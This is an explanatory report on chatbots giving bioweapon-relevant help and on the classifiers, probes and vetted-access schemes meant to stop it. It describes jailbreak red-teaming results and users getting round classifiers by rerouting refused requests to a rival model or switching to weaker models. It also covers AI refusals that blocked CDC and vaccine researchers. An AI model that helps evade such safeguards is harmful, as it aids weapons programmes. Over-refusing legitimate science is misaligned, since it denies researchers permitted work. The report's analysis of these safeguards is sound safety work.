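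The original rating was expected. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its High level (Fortune, 2025). Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, notes that OpenAI publicly treated GPT-5 as High at launch and that GPT-5.6 has the same rating. If the Journal is right, the lower rating came between these two public ratings of High.

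A company might lower a rating because new tests found less danger than it had feared, which would be good practice. It might also do so because the safeguards that come with a high rating annoy its customers, which would be a serious failure. The change alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The worry about blocking researchers has some basis. Digi.no reports that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used it to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026. Like the dangerous answers, this is a single reported incident, but such refusals could also do serious harm if they slowed the response to an epidemic.

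OpenAI replied publicly that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could hurt people and tests every model before release. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* quotes a spokesperson who called OpenAI's safety measures "significantly stronger" than before. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that the company's systems blocked most of the requests in question. None of this contradicts the Journal's main finding, because a safeguard could stop nine requests in ten and dozens of people could still get detailed answers.

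### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest account by any company of how scientists use its models for worrying biology. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of these working scientists intended harm, a point Fox Business also stresses in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

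The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to use gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but the application named civilian researchers while placing the experiments at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

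Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company does not offer Claude. After customers ran into refusals, the platform's developer had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not report what the other model answered. It banned the accounts and told the other companies, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, which suggests that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

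Anthropic's classifier worked as intended here, but the scientists may have got help from another model anyway. Measuring a single company's refusals can't reveal this. If users can switch between models, the help available to them depends on the most permissive model that is good enough for the task. Claude also wrote much of the code for the rerouting mechanism. This dangerous contribution looked like ordinary software engineering, as it did in Lukosiute's experiment with a biological model.

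In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The company sees the case as evidence that its safeguards restrict such users to models that can't help them much.

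That seems broadly right, but Anthropic made the estimate itself, without a comparison group. The company also writes that Claude helped the researcher interpret results and decide which experiments to do first, which sounds like more than clerical work. The Times had run into the same policy in April. When its reporters asked Claude about a crop disease, the chatbot refused and offered an older model, which answered in detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. The policy depends on Anthropic correctly judging what the older models can do.

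In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to draft a grant application for a laboratory with high-containment facilities. The project was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and what to do if parts of the project failed. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Knowing which gene to remove is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen the virus's ability to evade the immune system.

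This is the report's clearest example of a model saving an expert time, since drafting such an application by hand usually takes weeks. It is harder to know whether the draft was any good, and a grant application is only a plan for work that hasn't been done.

The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom molecules and build software that optimises them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep its descriptions of some agents vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic writes was by design. It is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these were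 trained scientists working on new compounds.

So these exchanges don't count as failures of the classifier, and a test of the classifier would not have flagged them. They fall between Anthropic's two capability thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work in such areas, because a technical question doesn't reveal the intention behind it. It argues that companies should offer advanced biology only through trusted-access programmes, which check who the user is. Anthropic already sells its strongest models to vetted customers, so the conclusion suits its business, but the two toxin cases support it.

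### How much the five cases prove

Anthropic claims that researchers with links to certain states do significant dual-use work and get around its restrictions to use Claude for it. It does not claim that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. It examined 30 days of activity associated with such researchers' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

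The bird flu researcher's concealed identity is weaker grounds for suspicion than it seems. Anthropic treats it as a sign that the researcher knew the work needed to stay covert. But the users in all five cases were in regions where Anthropic doesn't allow access, and anyone there has to conceal something to use Claude, even for harmless research. Secrecy about the toxins' identities in progress reports is more suspicious, though research programmes also keep details vague for commercial reasons.

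Anthropic warns that a researcher with innocent intentions can work for a harmful programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a complete record of what a scientist asked and an honest account of why might not reveal what the employer planned to do with the results.

None of the report's biology cases includes an outcome, but one of its other cases does. A group of engineers in northern Yemen with an apparent military purpose used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. They already had the hardware and much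 of the expertise, and they used Claude in place of the programmers they lacked. The case involves conventional weapons, so it can't show what would happen in biology.

### Criminal cases

In a criminal case, the police usually have evidence of intent that a company lacks. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract ricin. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

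The arrest doesn't prove the allegations, and the account of the chatbot's role comes from one investigator. Even if a court confirms all of it, we can learn little about uplift from this case, because a physician can read medical and chemical literature, and people were trying to make ricin long before chatbots existed. To learn whether ChatGPT made a difference, investigators would need the full conversation and some idea of where he would have got stuck without the chatbot.

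Police have also found chatbot queries in cases that involved explosives. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas announced that a soldier who had blown up a rented vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said, much as it had in the Indian case, that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings against illegal activity.

Pearl argues that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given violent people so far is closer to general advice and encouragement than to a new capability. He cites reports that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping and then used them in a successful attack. He suggests that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much.

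He may be right about the motorcycles, but a reader can't ask a book why an attempt failed, which is what the engineers in Yemen asked Claude. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the Journal that the near-term risk is lone attackers with some university biology using a model to plan small attacks, such as contaminating food. This roughly fits the accusation in Gujarat. Chaudhry expects larger attacks to become possible over the coming years, but no criminal case so far shows this happening.

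### A recipe for poison gas

A chatbot can give dangerous instructions even when the user means no harm. In a well-known example from 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched a chatbot that turned customers' leftovers into recipes. The Guardian reported that August that people had begun entering things that were not food. When one user listed several household cleaning products, the bot suggested mixing them into a refreshing drink, which would have produced a toxic gas. The company said that a small minority of customers were using the tool inappropriately and that it would keep improving it.

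The user was testing the bot and was in no danger. But the bot presented the mixture as a drink, and a child or a confused adult might have believed it. This is the opposite of the weapons problem, because the answer was dangerous to the person who received it and the remedy was to give the system more knowledge of chemistry, or to make it apply the knowledge it had. The bot ran on an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and a simple list of permitted ingredients would have prevented the answer.

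### How often, compared with what, and what nobody saw

Adding up cases like these does not reliably show whether models are giving dangerous answers more often. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), is a short AI-generated summary of press coverage of expert transcripts. A count of such entries measures how often journalists write about dangerous answers, so it would rise if newspapers became more interested in the subject, even if the models had become safer.

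Company data are closer to a real count, but they have to be compared with the total number of requests. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, or about 900 billion a year. Suppose that 500 users each sent it 20 requests about poisons or biological weapons over a year. Even if it gave a dangerous answer to every one, those answers would make up only about one in 90 million. "Hundreds" is the number of people who asked, but the number who got an answer they could use is more important.

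A company that read a random million of those requests would have about a 99 percent chance of finding none of the dangerous ones, so it has to use classifiers to search for suspicious conversations. Its count depends on what the classifiers look for. When a company finds 300 dangerous users, the total is about 333 if its monitoring catches 90 percent of such users, and 3,000 if it catches 10 percent.

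Companies could estimate how many dangerous conversations they miss in the way ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a classifier finds 200 dangerous conversations, a separate investigation finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The classifier caught half of the conversations the investigation found. If it catches half of all dangerous conversations, the total is about 400, and both methods missed 150. This assumes that a conversation missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. But a user who is careful enough to escape one method will probably escape the other, so the estimate would be too low. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs.

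Anthropic thinks the most capable users are the least likely to appear in these records, because a skilled group can make its work look beneficial. It also thinks someone who openly states a harmful purpose is probably not very sophisticated. If so, the records overrepresent careless people and jokers, who are the least able to build anything. Companies also have no records of what people ask an open-weight model on their own computers.

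Records of real use also lack a control group to show what the person would have done without the model. In the Gujarat case, OpenAI's statement that the information was already online might be correct, but it doesn't establish that this man would have found and understood it on his own. In Anthropic's platform case, if Claude had been the only model that refused, its counterfactual uplift would have been close to zero even if it had answered, because another company's model would have provided the answer anyway.

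Biological attacks are too rare to show within a few years whether chatbots have made them more common. According to the Times, there have been a few dozen around the world since 1970, most of them fairly small. If we take that to mean 40, the average is about two every three years. If chatbots doubled the rate, we would expect about four attacks in three years, but even at the old rate there is about a one in six chance of four or more.

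## Safeguards that screen requests and answers

A developer that can't predict a dangerous answer may still be able to stop it before the user reads it. Amodei's conclusion that developers can't rule out such answers in advance holds only if no second system can check what the model writes. Anthropic and OpenAI now run such systems on conversations about biological and chemical weapons. The value of these systems depends on how many dangerous answers they stop and how many legitimate users they block.

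### How a classifier stops an answer

Anthropic has published the most detail on these safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules permit subjects such as high-school chemistry and restrict others, such as how to obtain controlled chemicals. A language model with no refusal training then writes example questions and answers on both permitted and restricted subjects. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the result.

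One classifier checks the user's request. After each token of the answer, a second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. To cover a new danger, the developer adds rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without changing the main model.

The developer also chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless conversations, so a figure for attacks stopped means little without the figure for extra refusals.

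### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways, and people often confuse the results. In the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no participant had gotten answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a commercial product.

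The second version was cheaper and refused fewer requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of it using automated attacks with questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic then ran a bug bounty challenging people to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

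A single success may not help someone building a weapon much, even if 4.4 percent of attempts succeed. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 restricted questions, and each attempt has an independent 4.4 percent chance of working. The attacker would need about 23 attempts per question, or about 455 in total, and the 435 failures would give the company many chances to notice him. With a reliable universal jailbreak, he might need only 20 attempts. This is why Anthropic tests mainly for universal jailbreaks. Those tests are less informative about the risk from a trained scientist who needs only one or two answers.

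### Detectors that read internal activity

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two main changes. One was to judge each answer together with the request that led to it, since some answers look harmless on their own. The other was to use the model's own activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

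*p = σ(w · h + b)*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and *σ* a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

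During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that the probe learned to respond to sustained signs of harm. This was meant to keep a single alarming word from stopping a conversation about, for example, the history of smallpox.

In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a second classifier. The final score combines the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's. This combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the second classifier tended to make different mistakes, though their mistakes may still be correlated.

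Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
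| One classifier that sees both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and well established. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. At the old system's failure rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The newest system may well be stronger, but one failure is too few to be confident of that. The tests also used different models, with some changes to the questions and rewards.

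The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent fall, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But its old system, as rebuilt for this study, refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. The 0.05 percent is also a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If biology made up 1 percent of requests and accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse 5 percent of biology questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

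Outside testers still find failures. Experts defeated the two-stage system that has no probe, though it took substantial effort. Cisco's researchers tested 15 models from five companies and succeeded in 8 to 88 percent of attempts, depending on the model, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. A beginner who uses such an attack may therefore receive a wrong answer and not know it. The large difference between the two results worries the team because it suggests that someone could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

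### Milder failures

A developer can also train the model so that its mistakes do less harm. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards answers for being both helpful and safe, teaches a model to answer in full, give general information without practical detail, or refuse and suggest something else. The choice depends mainly on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should withhold even general information that it would otherwise give.

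Yuan and colleagues tried this on 620 prompts related to biological risk. An automated grader rated 42.7 percent of the unsafe answers from o3, which had ordinary refusal training, as moderately or highly harmful. It gave that rating to 14.7 percent of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. These percentages describe how bad the unsafe answers were, not how often they occurred.

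GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways. In a controlled comparison that varied only the safety training, unsafe answers again became milder, but the share of safe answers stayed about the same. The clearest gain was in helpfulness, which rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. So for biology, the new training mainly lets a model help more people at a similar failure rate, and makes the failures less serious.

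Some researchers would rather not change which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's activations so that the model still refuses, but explains why and offers an alternative.

### Few attackers, many false alarms

Screening is much harder than a classifier's accuracy suggests, because most people who ask about biology mean no harm. Suppose a company receives 10 million biology queries, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious queries and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag 9 malicious queries and about 10,000 harmless ones.

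- It stops 10 × 0.9 = 9 malicious queries.
- It blocks 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000, legitimate ones.

Of the roughly 10,000 queries the classifier flags, 9 are malicious, or about one in 1,100. It classifies 99.9 percent of all queries correctly, but nearly everyone it blocks has made a legitimate request. For half of the flagged queries to be malicious, it would have to flag fewer than one legitimate query in a million.

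The company could send flagged queries to a second check. This check might also catch 90 percent of malicious queries and wrongly flag 1 percent of legitimate ones, with mistakes unrelated to the first classifier's. If so, about 100 legitimate queries would stay blocked, but on average only 8.1 of the 10 malicious queries would be blocked, because each added check can let some through.

Monitoring whole accounts can work better than judging each query separately. A legitimate user who sends 100 queries has about a one in ten chance of setting off at least one false alarm, but less than a one in 6,000 chance of setting off three or more. Someone who sends ten malicious queries will almost certainly set off at least three. A company could therefore investigate only accounts with several alarms and avoid investigating nearly all legitimate users.

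This depends on false alarms being random, and they aren't. A virologist who studies a dangerous pathogen uses the same suspicious vocabulary every day, so she triggers false alarms repeatedly and her account looks like an attacker's. The 10,000 blocked queries in the example would come disproportionately from people who study dangerous diseases.

### The cost of refusing too much

In the best-known case, Claude refused to answer researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the 2026 cruise-ship outbreak. The Next Web identifies the disease as hantavirus.

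Another scientist was responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in the country. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help him choose parts of the virus for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, guided him through the design, and he was soon ready to test candidates in his laboratory.

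This is one person's account, and he may have worded his questions differently for each chatbot. If it is accurate, the two American companies' safeguards hindered him without keeping the information from anyone, because a third model supplied it. A malicious user could have switched models just as easily. The scientist accepts that biological safeguards are necessary, but worries that companies design them without thinking about researchers in poorer countries, who work on the diseases common there.

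Users make similar complaints in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One user who studies diabetes reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for an extra check at every turn and occasionally blocks harmless requests. Angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, so the thread can't show how common these problems are.

Companies have an incentive to listen to these complaints, since researchers who meet too many refusals will switch to a competitor. But companies also have reason to be cautious. Anthropic writes that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance. It therefore put much broader restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and accepted that they would block legitimate research.

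### Access for vetted users

When an answer would be useful to a vaccine laboratory but dangerous in public, a company can give it only to users it has verified. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes this distinction in its test. Some of its prompts are requests that a model should refuse from everyone, and 144 are harmless questions that it should always answer. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public. If a model treats all users alike, it must either refuse these requests from verified researchers or answer them for the public.

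Vetting users lowers the share of queries that are malicious. In the earlier example, that share was one in a million. If checks on identity and employer reduced it to one in 100 million among approved users, the company could relax its classifier for them and still expect fewer dangerous answers per query. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind-6, and Anthropic does it with its Mythos models.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a credential is evidence of training but not of good intentions, and the main suspect in the 2001 letter attacks was a senior biodefence researcher with excellent credentials. Second, vetting favours large institutions. One user on OpenAI's forum writes that scientists in small university laboratories often can't get the required business account, for administrative or financial reasons, and pay for a personal one instead. The Nigerian vaccine project might well have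 had the same problem.

Vetting can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic argues that companies need to keep at least basic records of use to detect misuse, even by customers they have approved. In its case of the platform that served virologists in unsupported regions, the operator hid the content of conversations by using a service that retained no data. Many legitimate companies also want such a service, to keep an AI company from storing their unpublished research.

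### What the text of a conversation leaves out

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that whether an output is harmful depends on its context, which the model usually lacks. Its main example is a persuasive email, which a business could send to customers or a fraudster could send with a malicious link added. The text the model writes could be identical in both cases, and the model has no information about which use will follow. The essay compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse.

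They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, and that a developer who keeps adjusting a model to make it safe is looking for the solution in the wrong place. An email filter, for instance, can detect a malicious link no matter who or what wrote the message.

Two years later, Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its two toxin cases, that in highly technical dual-use areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because a drug developer and a weapons programme can send the same request.

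Anthropic makes a narrower claim, though. It still thinks classifiers work well for the tasks it designed them for, such as stopping novices from getting help with known weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for these tasks. Unlike a marketing email, which is harmless in most hands, a complete and correct protocol for making a pandemic virus is too dangerous to give to the general public, and a classifier can flag it without information about who is asking.

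Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defences outside the AI system, while Anthropic wants to give the system the missing context by checking who the user is. Which approach is better depends partly on how good the outside defences are. Email providers have filtered fraud for decades, and if a message gets through, the damage is usually limited. The closest equivalent in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Righetti and colleagues want governments to make mandatory. Until that screening is reliable, the case for blocking answers about pathogens is stronger than the case for blocking persuasive emails.

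Companies now design safeguards somewhat more in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Classifiers, account histories and identity checks are parts of the service that a company builds around a model, so the same weights can be fairly safe inside that service and dangerous outside it.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measurements applies to open-weight models. When a company hosts a model, every request and answer passes through its servers, where the classifiers run. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computer and can leave the classifiers out. A probe, which reads the model's activations, has the same limitation because the user controls the software that would act on its warning. The company also has no account to suspend or history to examine.

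The effects of refusal training and safe-completion training remain in a model's weights when they are released, but users can undo them with further training. Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining is the main protection that might survive this, but it has worked only partly and in small models. Reflection AI found that several open-weight models already score far above expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

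Developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities without its safeguards through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The new model does not inherit the classifiers that screen the original. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, because it picks up general reasoning skill. If so, a filter that blocks dangerous biology would do little to keep the new model from gaining those abilities. Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and outsiders can't check the experiments.

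### What the law requires

Current law mostly requires developers to assess and disclose risks, and lets them choose their safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties also cover open-weight models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law sets a maximum rate of dangerous answers or requires a classifier.

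The United States has no comparable federal law, and no American statute specifically required Anthropic to stop the conversations in its five cases. The physician Céline Gounder (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*) stresses that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily. She also writes that there are "no legal guardrails" against such use, which overlooks California's law.

The federal government can still intervene through other powers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred access from abroad and by foreign citizens inside the United States. An official said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.
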